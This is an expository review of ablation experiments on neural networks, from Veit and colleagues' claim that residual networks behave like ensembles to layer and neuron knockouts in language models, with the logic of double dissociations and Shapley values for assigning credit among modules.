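Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing gives an error rate of 90%. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, and gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any of them. They trained neither network with layers missing. To delete a residual block, they replaced its output with zero and left the skip connection in place.

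Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a block had a noticeable effect only if it was one of the few downsampling blocks, which lower the image's resolution, and even then the harm was modest. A 200-layer residual network with 66 blocks, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, gave similar results, though deleting its downsampling blocks did more harm.

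In the second test, Veit and colleagues deleted up to 20 random blocks at once. The error rate rose smoothly from about 6%, reaching around 20% after ten deletions, and performance was severely impaired after twenty. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or one in 1,024. The paper gives this fraction as roughly $10^{-6}$, but that is the fraction left after twenty deletions.

The third test kept every block but swapped randomly chosen pairs with matching dimensions. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling, though the shuffling was fairly mild. Veit and colleagues measured it by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the original order, and their plot ends near 0.84, where about 8% of all pairs of blocks are in reversed order.

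The "relatively shallow" in the title comes from a separate experiment on training. More than 95% of the paths through 54 blocks pass through between 19 and 35 of them. Veit and colleagues sampled paths of each length and measured how much of the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, reached the input along each path. The gradient shrank exponentially with path length. When they accounted for the number of paths of each length, almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained with only 23 random blocks active at a time, so that training used mainly short paths, had an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network. Long paths are evidently unnecessary for training, but this doesn't show which computations an ordinarily trained network uses to classify an image.

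### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument from deletion to ensemble has four premises:

1. The network's output is a sum over $2^n$ paths.
2. Deleting a block removes half of the paths and leaves the rest as they were.
3. The error rises smoothly as the number of paths falls.
4. A smooth dependence on the number of members is characteristic of ensembles.

The conference that accepted the paper, NIPS (2016), published six reviews of the submitted version, and between them the reviewers questioned most of this.

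One reviewer pointed out that the expansion into $2^n$ separate terms is exact only if the blocks are linear, meaning that $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$. Suppose that $f_1$ copies its input and $f_2$ outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. If $y_0 = 0.8$, then $f_1$ adds 0.8, $f_2$ receives 1.6 and adds 0.6, and the output is 2.2. If we compute the four paths separately, the path that skips both blocks and the path through $f_1$ alone each give 0.8. The path through $f_2$ alone and the path through both blocks each give zero, because $f_2$ receives only 0.8 each time. The paths sum to 1.6, which is 0.6 less than the actual output. Without linearity, the reviewer counted only one term per block plus the input, which gives four terms for three blocks, as in the equation above.

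The same example undermines the second premise. Deleting $f_1$ changes the output of $f_2$ from 0.6 to zero, even though $f_2$ itself has not been altered. Such changes cannot have been disastrous in the real network, because the error rate would have risen sharply. But Veit and colleagues recorded the error rate, not the outputs of the remaining blocks, so the experiment doesn't show that those outputs stayed the same.

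The third premise holds for blocks, but it is doubtful for paths. The intact network has about 18 quadrillion paths, and after twenty deletions it still has 17 billion. An ensemble gains less and less from each extra member, so one of that size should not notice the loss. Shared errors don't help, since they make extra members worth even less. Yet the network became much worse. Veit and colleagues reply that only short paths matter and that deletion mainly removes long ones. By their formula, the fraction of paths of length $x$ that survive $d$ deletions is

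$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}.$$

Deleting ten blocks therefore leaves 34% of the five-block paths, 10% of the ten-block paths and 1.5% of the seventeen-block paths. About 2.5 billion ten-block paths remain, so a shortage of voting paths cannot explain the damage. Either the surviving paths got worse or the units that matter are the 54 blocks rather than the paths.

As for the fourth premise, many things that are not ensembles degrade smoothly. A reviewer offered the simpler explanation that each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs, and the reviewer's own experiments on residual networks supported this. Removing one small term from a large sum does little harm, whether or not the terms are predictions. The reviewer argued that if "ensemble" is broad enough to cover this case, the claim becomes vacuous. Another reviewer noted that the submission did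 not define an ensemble, even roughly.

The reviewers also raised the possibility of an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all vote the same way. The three tests do not rule this out, because Veit and colleagues never extracted the members' individual answers. They therefore had no evidence for two of the conditions for a vote, that members on their own predict better than chance and that their errors are partly independent.

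The published paper is more cautious than the submission. Its earlier title was "Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks", and Veit and colleagues thank the reviewers for suggesting the new one. One reviewer had written that "behave like exponential ensembles" would be reasonably well supported. Veit and colleagues also concede that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". Read this way, the claim is a comparison of damage curves, and it is true and informative. The VGG result shows that a deletion can ruin a trained network, and the residual network's survival shows that it is not a chain in which every block is essential. But the paper goes further when it infers from the same curves that the paths do not strongly depend on one another.

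### Refining one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the same results without treating the network as an ensemble. Downsampling steps divide a residual network into a few stages. On their account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks improve that estimate without changing what the features represent. If one block is missing, the next receives a less accurate estimate of the same features, which it can still improve.

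Suppose a stage has to estimate the number 10. It starts at 6, and each of its three blocks moves the estimate half of the remaining distance, to 8, 9 and 9.5. Without the first block, the other two move the estimate from 6 to 8 and then to 9. The deletion lowers the final estimate by only 0.5, although the missing block had added 2, because the remaining blocks take larger steps. Deleting two blocks lowers it by 1.5, and deleting all three lowers it by 3.5. The damage grows smoothly, and shuffling the blocks has no effect. The blocks are not voting, though, because each one outputs a correction to the current estimate, such as the last block's 0.5, and not a separate estimate of 10.

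If the three blocks were voters that always added 2, 1 and 0.5, deleting the first would reduce the total by the full 2. The interaction between two deletions (the joint damage minus the two separate damages) would be zero, but for the refining blocks it is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5, or +0.5.

| Result of a knockout | If paths vote | If blocks refine one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion does little harm | Expected | Expected |
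| Downsampling blocks matter more | Unexplained, since every block lies on half of the paths | Expected, since they begin a new set of features |
| Swapping blocks within a stage does little harm | Unexplained, since it creates paths that training never used | Expected |
| Outputs of later blocks after a deletion | Unchanged | Changed, making up part of the loss |
| Interaction between two deletions, on an additive scale | About zero | Positive |
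| One block's output taken alone | Predicts the answer better than chance | Need not predict anything |

Veit and colleagues reported the results in the first three rows, which refinement explains better than the ensemble account does. One of the reviewers also thought that the shuffling test didn't sufficiently support the ensemble claim. The last three rows would distinguish the explanations more clearly, but they require measurements inside the damaged network.

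Greff and colleagues tested a different prediction. If every block in a stage estimates the same features, its error should average zero, and so should its output, which is the change from one estimate to the next. They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, though not in the fourth, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence, since any running sum gets closer to its final value as fewer terms remain. The near-zero average matters more for knockouts. One of the reviewers had wondered why deleting a block doesn't disrupt later blocks by removing a constant they rely on. If a block's average output is near zero, that constant is small, and zero is a fair replacement for the output.

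Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made the idea of refinement more precise. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training minimizes, $h_j$ the running sum at block $j$ and $F_j$ the block's output, then for small outputs

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

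Training lowers the loss by making each term negative, which pushes every block to move the running sum in a direction that reduces the loss. In four kinds of residual network, the measured directions matched this expectation, most clearly in the later blocks. Those blocks mainly corrected borderline images, where a change in probability of less than 10% would flip the answer.

Neither finding is evidence against voting, because any block that adds evidence for the right answer moves the sum in a direction that lowers the loss, and any small addition changes only close decisions. Deleting blocks was more informative. In two of the networks, which lacked the extra convolution layers that usually separate the stages, the first block changed the running sum by up to twice its size, and deleting the first few blocks was catastrophic. Deleting most later blocks hardly mattered. Jastrzębski and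 colleagues conclude that early blocks build new features and later blocks refine them, but allow that the ensemble view may also be partly right.

### Exact expansions

The objection that real blocks are not linear has led to two attempts at a correct expansion. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block's output by a number $\lambda$ and expand the network in powers of it:

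$$R(z) = z + \lambda\sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3).$$

The first sum is much like a committee, because it adds the outputs of $n$ one-block models, each applied to the original input $z$. The second sum contains a term for every pair of blocks. The derivative $F_j'$ describes how the block $F_j$ responds to a small change in its input, so each term is the change that an earlier block causes in a later one.

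Dherin and Munn present the formula as a proof of the ensemble view and treat the higher sums as further ensembles of more complex models. They acknowledge that the members share parameters. Under a stricter definition of voting, the second and later sums measure how far the network departs from a vote, because they exist only where one block's contribution depends on another's. The first sum dominates only if $\lambda$ is small, and in an ordinary residual network $\lambda$ is 1. The expansion is also local. In the two-block example above, the derivative of $f_2$ at 0.8 is zero, so the formula does not capture the 0.6, and neither does the path count.

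Dherin and Munn's experiments suggest that the higher terms are useful. They trained networks of 100 blocks on CIFAR-10 without the normalization layers that usually keep the running sum from growing too large. With $\lambda = 1/n$, which turns the first sum into a plain average and shrinks the higher terms, accuracy was 87.5%. With the larger value $1/\sqrt{n}$, it was 89.0%, the same as for a standard network with normalization. Dherin and Munn suggest that $1/n$ may suppress the higher terms too much.

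In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided approximation by running every possible knockout. ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks and therefore 256 subnetworks, one for each set of blocks that can remain. They ran all 256 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and all 65,536 subnetworks of the 16-block ResNet-34 on 1,000 images.

Yan and colleagues first averaged the logits of all the subnetworks. The average favored the same answer as the full network on only 0.6% of images in ResNet-18 and 2.5% in ResNet-34. They conclude that the outputs of subnetworks are not additive path contributions. But the average would fail to match the full network even if the paths did add up. In a linear network, a path through $x$ blocks is complete in only one out of every $2^x$ subnetworks, so averaging has the same effect as halving every block's output. When Yan and colleagues halved every block's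 output in ResNet-18, the answer stayed the same on only 5.2% of images. The low agreement is better evidence about the subnetworks themselves than about additivity. The typical subnetwork lacks half of the blocks, and the average of such subnetworks is nearly useless. Unlike dropout, ordinary training evidently does not train thinned networks to be right on their own.

They then split the full output exactly into one term for each set of blocks. The term for a pair is the output with both blocks, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. Larger sets follow the same pattern, so each term contains only what the terms for smaller sets leave out. If the blocks were linear, each term would be one of Veit's paths. If the blocks only added separate evidence, all terms for two or more blocks would be zero. But in ResNet-18, the terms for sets of four to six blocks held 71.6%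 of the total squared size for the predicted class. The share peaked at sets of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34.

As a baseline, suppose the 256 outputs were unrelated random numbers. A term for $k$ blocks combines $2^k$ outputs, so its expected square grows as $2^k$, and there are $\binom{8}{k}$ such terms. Sets of four to six blocks would then account for 72% of the total, which is nearly what Yan and colleagues found. For ResNet-34, the average set size weighted by squared size would be 10.7, and they measured 9.9. The peaks are therefore poor evidence of mechanisms that join five or ten particular blocks. They do show that we cannot predict the outputs of heavily damaged networks by adding up the effects of single blocks. A network with only one or two blocks missing may still be close to additive.

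The terms depend on what the image shows, so they are not entirely random. Yan and colleagues described each image by its 32 largest terms for the predicted class, then found the image with the most similar description. In ResNet-18, the match belonged to the same class 24.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. They call this soft routing. Every block runs on every image, but different images rely on different combinations of blocks. The average harm from deleting a block can therefore hide large differences between kinds of input. Harder images did not rely on noticeably larger or more numerous combinations.

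### Deleting layers from language models

Transformers also have a residual stream, so the same questions arise for language models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) repeated the single-layer deletions and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer caused a nearly imperceptible rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. They see the earlier results on residual networks as strong support for the idea that neighbouring layers encode similar representations. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deeper models were more robust. Lad and colleagues propose that language models pass through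 four stages, one of which, "prediction ensembling", begins around the middle layers.

These results leave open whether a layer's contribution stays the same when another layer is missing. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the output of every later layer changed, relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the prediction of the current word just as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers perform mostly independent but important computations.

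This is the deletion finding closest to what we would expect if the layers were voting. Each of the later layers contributes something that matters, and its contribution depends little on the others. Csordás and colleagues describe these layers as refining the probabilities of the next word, but this differs from refinement in Greff's sense, where later blocks respond to the error left by earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether each layer's contribution favours the right answer on its own, or whether the layers make errors on different inputs.

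They also found no sign that the model uses more of its layers on harder problems. In another test, they predicted the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. Smaller steps would make removing any one layer less damaging, whether or not the layers vote.

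A different picture comes from Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, who studied seven smaller models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. For two neighbouring layers with outputs $g_i$ and $g_j$, they computed

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h),$$

the change in the second layer's output that is due to the first. It would be zero if the layers were independent voters. At the start of the training record, its average size was between 30% and 43% of the second layer's output. By the end it was between 52% and 80%. Training therefore made neighbouring layers more dependent on each other.

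Kim and Lim then subtracted this joint part from the residual stream. As a control, they instead subtracted a random vector of the same size at the same place. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint part multiplied perplexity by 6.6, while subtracting the random vector multiplied it by 3.0. They repeated the comparison for groups of up to six neighbouring layers, and subtracting the joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and group size, though sometimes only slightly more. The damage therefore depends on more than the size of what is subtracted, contrary to the simplest reading of the reviewer's suggestion about small outputs.

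The disagreement with Csordás and colleagues depends partly on which layers are examined. Kim and Lim average over the whole depth of a model, but in Pythia-410M the joint computation is concentrated in the early interior layers. The effect of removing several layers at once also depends on their position. The intact Pythia-410M has a perplexity of 34.7, which rises to 126.5 without layers 12 to 15 and to 15,978 without layers 5 to 8. Any voting that takes place is therefore more likely to be among later layers.

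Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted the losses of about 200 trained language models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly as one over the number of layers. An ensemble whose members made independent errors would show the same pattern, because the variance of an average of $\ell$ independent errors is proportional to $1/\ell$. But in their small test networks, gradual refinement along a smooth path sometimes gave the same law. They favour averaging as the explanation because neighbouring layers' updates to the residual stream point in largely unrelated directions, whereas updates along a smooth path should be similar.

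Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found that layers' updates to the residual stream are correlated. They measured how similar the residual stream is after different layers and used these similarities to calculate an effective number of layers. The formula is much the same as the one used to calculate how many independent voters a group of correlated voters is equivalent to. For models with 32 to 64 layers, the effective number was only 1.15 to 2.30.

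The low effective depths follow mostly from the stream being a running sum. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size, completely unrelated to the other layers' updates. The states after layer $l$ and a later layer $m$ share everything added up to layer $l$, and their similarity on this measure is $l/m$. For three layers, the similarities are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, which give an effective depth of 1.5. For $L$ layers, the effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. A low effective depth is therefore not evidence that layers contribute nothing or that a knockout would be harmless.

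Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below even this reference value, most of them by 20% to 44%. Gahtan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to correlation between the updates. This appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result, at least partly because the two groups measure different things. Liu and colleagues compare the directions of two updates on the same word. Gahtan and colleagues ignore direction and test whether passages that are similar in one layer are also similar in another. Two layers can write in perpendicular directions and still carry the same information about the input, including any errors. The first measure would show such layers as independent, while the second would show them as redundant.

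## How is a module's role inferred from the abilities its removal damages?

Researchers infer what a layer does by deleting it and comparing the damage across several tasks. Measuring overall accuracy alone would show only how much the network depends on the layer. The reasoning behind this comparison comes from neuropsychology, the study of what people can and cannot do after brain damage.

### Single and double dissociations

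If knocking out a module harms task A much more than task B, the result is a single dissociation. If knocking out another module does the reverse, the two results form a double dissociation. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a classic example from reading disorders. One patient, KT, could read all regular and invented words but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. One common explanation is that the brain has two reading routes, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words.

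A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because task A may be more fragile. Suppose a module adds 1 to the margin of the right answer in both tasks, and the intact network's margin is 0.5 in task A and 3 in task B. Removing the module makes the network fail at A but not at B, although the module contributed equally to both.

A double dissociation, in which one knockout hurts task A more and the other hurts task B more, shows that the knockouts differ in the kind of damage they do as well as the amount. If only the amount mattered, and performance on both tasks fell as damage grew, the more damaging knockout would be at least as bad for both tasks.

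This argument requires comparing the two knockouts on each task. Comparing the two tasks after each knockout can mislead, as Bullinaria explains. Suppose both tasks depend on the same ten units. Accuracy at A starts at 100% and falls by 8 points for each unit removed, while accuracy at B stays at 95% until six units are gone and then drops to 20%. A network missing four units scores 68% at A and 95% at B. A network missing eight scores 36% at A and 20% at B. Each network is better at a different task, which looks like a double dissociation. But the less damaged network is better than the other at both tasks, so the amount of damage explains the whole pattern. Psychologists call this a resource artefact.

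Even a genuine double dissociation need not mean that each module serves only one task. Suppose module 1 adds 1.0 to the correct answer's margin in task A and 0.9 in task B, module 2 adds 0.9 in A and 1.0 in B, and the rest of the network subtracts 0.95 in both, leaving a margin of 0.95 in each task. Removing module 1 lowers the margin to −0.05 in A and 0.05 in B, so the network fails only at A. Removing module 2 swaps these margins, so the network fails only at B. Measured by accuracy, this is a perfect double dissociation, even though the two modules contribute almost equally to both tasks. Measuring the margins, or accuracy on a test set whose margins vary widely, would show how similar the modules are.

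### Can a network without separate modules produce one?

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the usual inference by damaging a neural network that simulates reading, taken from his earlier work with the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. The network turns a word's spelling into a pattern of activity that represents its meaning, and a set of "clean-up" units then pulls this pattern toward the nearest meaning the network has learned. Spellings and meanings are both spread over many units, and no unit is reserved for abstract words or for concrete ones. The only built-in difference between the two kinds of word is that the meanings of concrete words have more features.

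Damage to the connections from the spelling units mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words probably come to rely more on the clean-up units because they have more features for those units to use. The two sets of connections do different jobs, but neither job is specific to reading abstract or concrete words.

Random damage to either pathway could also produce either deficit. A researcher who damaged the same pathway many times could therefore pick out two cases that form a double dissociation. This is a serious problem for neuropsychology, where researchers have often inferred separate modules from one patient of each kind. It is less serious for knockouts if the researcher chooses the modules in advance and reports every result.

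Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over Plaut's result is mostly about terminology. In simulations, Bullinaria and Nick Chater damaged networks with a single hidden layer that had learned a mixture of regular and irregular items. Irregular items suffered first. Regular items did not suffer first as long as the network was large enough that single neurons did not act as modules. This is because regular words reinforce one another during training, so the network learns them more securely. Practice on "dint", for example, also improves the network's reading of "tint", whereas practice on "pint" makes it worse.

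Frequent words also withstand damage better, because the network practises them more often. When Bullinaria compared frequent irregular words with rare regular ones, general damage to a network without modules did produce a strong double dissociation. On either researcher's account, the pattern shows that two abilities depend on the network in different ways, but the difference may come from how the network was trained on the items.

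A double dissociation does not show how the parts of a module work together. If one group of eleven neurons handled task A and another handled task B, removing each group whole would give a double dissociation whether the neurons in each group voted or worked in a chain. Removing a single neuron would harm the group's task if the neurons worked in a chain, but might have no visible effect if they voted.

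### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron's activity can suggest a role before anyone removes it. Researchers measure its class selectivity by comparing its average activity on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the others, $\mu_{\text{other}}$:

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}.$$

A neuron whose activity averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, but the network may not rely on it to recognise cats. In 2018, Morcos and Barrett deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that selective neurons were no more important than neurons whose activity was hard to interpret. Selectivity describes only what a neuron responds to, while its importance also depends on how strongly later layers use its output and whether other neurons supply the same information.

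In the small digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, removing different single neurons caused very different patterns of damage. Removing neuron 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, and the harm fell almost entirely on 1s. Since 1s make up about 11% of the test images, misclassifying all of them would account for nearly the whole drop. Removing neuron 12 ruined recognition of 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s and lowered accuracy on 6s and 8s by around 30 points. Neuron 19's role is much easier to interpret, even though neuron 12 is far more important to the network.

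Removing neuron 19 harms recognition of 1s and largely spares 4s, but removing neuron 12 harms both, so the two neurons do not form a double dissociation. The results could mean that neuron 12 detects a feature several digits share and neuron 19 detects something particular to 1s, or that recognition of 1s is simply easier to disrupt. In 20 further networks, Meyes and colleagues found that accuracy on 1s and 4s usually varied more from one knockout to another than accuracy on 2s did. The pattern differed between networks, so a role found in one trained network may not exist in another.

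Removing pairs of neurons revealed further dependencies. With neurons 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s it had classified correctly after either removal alone. Meyes and colleagues interpret such cases as redundancy, meaning that either neuron can represent the feature when the other is missing. But they measured accuracy, and two neurons whose contributions add together can look like backups on that measure. In a 2020 follow-up, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, they concluded that neither a neuron's activity nor the damage from removing it is enough on its own to indicate its importance.

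### Removing clusters of neurons

If single neurons are too small a unit, researchers must decide how to group them. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) grouped neurons by their connections. They trained a classifier with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on small pictures of clothing, and removed 90% of its weights during training. A clustering algorithm then divided the neurons into ten groups, with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Because most groups spanned several layers, Filan and colleagues removed only the part of a group in one layer, and compared the damage with that from removing each of 100 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

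One cluster held 24.5% of the first layer's neurons. Removing it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while removing a random set of that size lowered it by 0.4 points on average. Another cluster held 52.7% of the third layer's neurons. Removing it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, while removing random sets of that size slightly improved accuracy. Nine of the 24 clusters met all the criteria for importance: at least 5% of the layer's neurons, a loss of more than one point, and more damage than any of the 100 random sets. Clustering neurons by their connections therefore finds groups that matter more than their size would suggest. Filan and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, so their results don't show what any group does.

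They also removed important clusters in pairs to find out which clusters pass information to which. If removing one cluster no longer mattered once another was gone, they inferred that information flows between the two. For example, removing one fourth-layer cluster from the intact network lowered performance by 1.4 points. When the large first-layer cluster was already gone, removing the fourth-layer cluster lowered it no further, as one would expect if the two formed a chain.

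Other pairs had the opposite interaction. Removing one first-layer cluster caused a 5.5-point drop and removing one second-layer cluster caused a 3.5-point drop, but removing both caused a 20.1-point drop, 11.1 more than the sum. The rule is less convincing when the first removal leaves the network sensitive to the loss of almost any large set of neurons. After the loss of a large third-layer cluster, removing a fourth-layer cluster caused a further 19.9-point drop, but Filan and colleagues still counted the fourth-layer cluster as unimportant in that condition because removing at least one of 50 random sets did as much harm. The further drop is therefore not evidence that information flows between those two clusters.

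The same researchers later replaced this paper with two others. One of them, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), extended the comparison to larger image classifiers. The researchers reasoned that removing a cluster should be harmful if its sub-task is necessary and no other cluster can do it. A cluster with a backup would therefore look unimportant even if its role was clear.

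Hod and colleagues ranked the damage from removing each cluster against the damage from removing 19 random sets of neurons, then combined the ranks in a statistic that gives extra weight to clusters near the top. By this measure, unusually many clusters were important, but the average cluster was not always more important than the average random set. Both results could occur if a few clusters did specialised work and the rest were arbitrary groups. Hod and colleagues also found that neurons in the same cluster shared a preference for certain image features more reliably than neurons in random sets did, but this was not true of preferences for certain classes. So a cluster's role, if it has one, is more likely to be detecting some feature than recognising one kind of object.

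### One network, different classes

Some networks are built from modules. *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine, 2023) describes a network made by connecting 24 recurrent networks of 32 units each. (A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and keeps an internal state.) The combined network received small photographs as sequences and sorted them into ten classes. The weights inside each subnetwork were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the input weights, the output weights and the connections between subnetworks.

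In one version, a central subnetwork exchanged signals with all the others, which had no direct connections to one another. This version classified 62.6% of test images correctly. Another version, in which a random half of all subnetwork pairs were connected, classified 68.9% correctly. Ennis and colleagues then removed each subnetwork in turn, without retraining. Removing the central subnetwork ruined the first version's accuracy, but more than half of the removals left it above 50%. The half-connected version was generally less resistant to removals, although it was more accurate when intact.

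Overall accuracy hid large differences between classes. The intact half-connected network recognised frogs and horses about equally well. Removing a subnetwork almost always did severe damage to its recognition of frogs, but usually had little effect on its recognition of horses. The subnetworks would seem to form a chain if we looked only at frogs, but to be voters or backups if we looked only at horses. A conclusion about how modules combine may therefore hold for some inputs but not others in the same network.

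The damaged network may have scored well on horses because it answered "horse" too often. Accuracy on horses counts only how many horses the network calls horses, so this bias would keep the score high even as the network misclassified other animals. Ennis and colleagues observed a similar error in the version with a central subnetwork, which answered "airplane" too often when they cut off the image input to subnetwork 10. When they instead removed that subnetwork's internal weights, the network became especially bad at recognising airplanes. The same kind of bias could explain why the digit classifier improved on 5s without neuron 3. To tell a preserved ability from a bias, a researcher has to count false alarms as well as correct answers.

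### Four kinds of ability in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this logic on current models. Neuroscientists have found partly separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar division, using 46 tasks in these four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

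Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For every neuron in the blocks between attention layers, Han and colleagues calculated

$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the alternative. A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that activity. The product estimates the effect of a knockout without performing one for each neuron. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of positively scoring neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined neurons on average, and two tasks from different domains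 shared 3.0%.

Han and colleagues then used knockouts to test whether these neurons matter. They selected neurons using one task, replaced their outputs while the model performed a different task, and repeated this for all pairs of tasks. The replacements were the neurons' values on the alternative prompt of the task being performed. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The sets of neurons within a model were similar in size, so the cross-domain knockouts also control for the number of neurons removed.

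| Domain | Loss on its other tasks, removing its own neurons | Loss on other domains' tasks, removing its neurons | Loss on its tasks, removing other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The numbers are accuracy points, averaged over the six models. Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation from the other domains. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, and neither of its two comparisons was statistically significant.

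In this design, the choice of replacement value can hide a neuron's importance. Two versions of an arithmetic problem have the same grammar, so a neuron that handles grammar may have the same output on both. Swapping one output for the other then changes nothing, even if the model needs the neuron. The small losses across domains could therefore be partly due to the test leaving such outputs unchanged. Han and colleagues repeated the knockouts with average values and with zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell below gives the loss on the domain's other tasks, then the loss on other domains' tasks.

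| Neurons removed | Opposite-answer value | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Setting a domain's neurons to average or zero values still harmed its own tasks 2.5 to 13 times as much as others, so the division between domains remains. However, the harm was much smaller, at most 8.5 points. The model often gives a wrong answer when these neurons carry the signal for it, but usually still answers correctly when they carry no signal. The neurons therefore influence the answer strongly, even though the model mostly doesn't need them. That would be consistent with a vote, in which making members switch sides does more harm than making them abstain, but also with backups elsewhere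 in the model.

The separation also depends on how many neurons are assigned to a task. When Han and colleagues removed the top 5% from Qwen2.5-32B, again using opposite-answer values, accuracy fell by 43.0 points in the same domain and 16.6 points in other domains, a ratio of only 2.6. The most influential neurons are specialised, while the many weaker ones contribute to several domains.

Some of the apparent specialisation might come from task format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Han and colleagues found that tasks shared more neurons within domains than across them, even after controlling for prompt similarity. In GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, the same method separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. These controls make format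 a less likely explanation for the overlap, but Han and colleagues did not apply them to the knockouts.

They also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the answer contained grammatical errors but drew the right physical conclusions. With the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons set to zero, the answer was grammatical but wrong. This is a double dissociation, but it rests on a single question.

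### Sharing credit among modules

All these studies rank modules by the damage from removing each one, whether the module is a neuron or a large group. Such a ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose a network scores 1. Module C contributes 0.2, and either module A or module B can supply the other 0.8 by itself. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the score, while removing C lowers it by 0.2. The ranking therefore puts C first, even though the network keeps most of its ability without C.

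The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members, avoids this error. Imagine starting with no modules and adding them one at a time in a random order. A module's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when it joins, over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the set $S$ present and there are $n$ modules in all, module $i$ has the value

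$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

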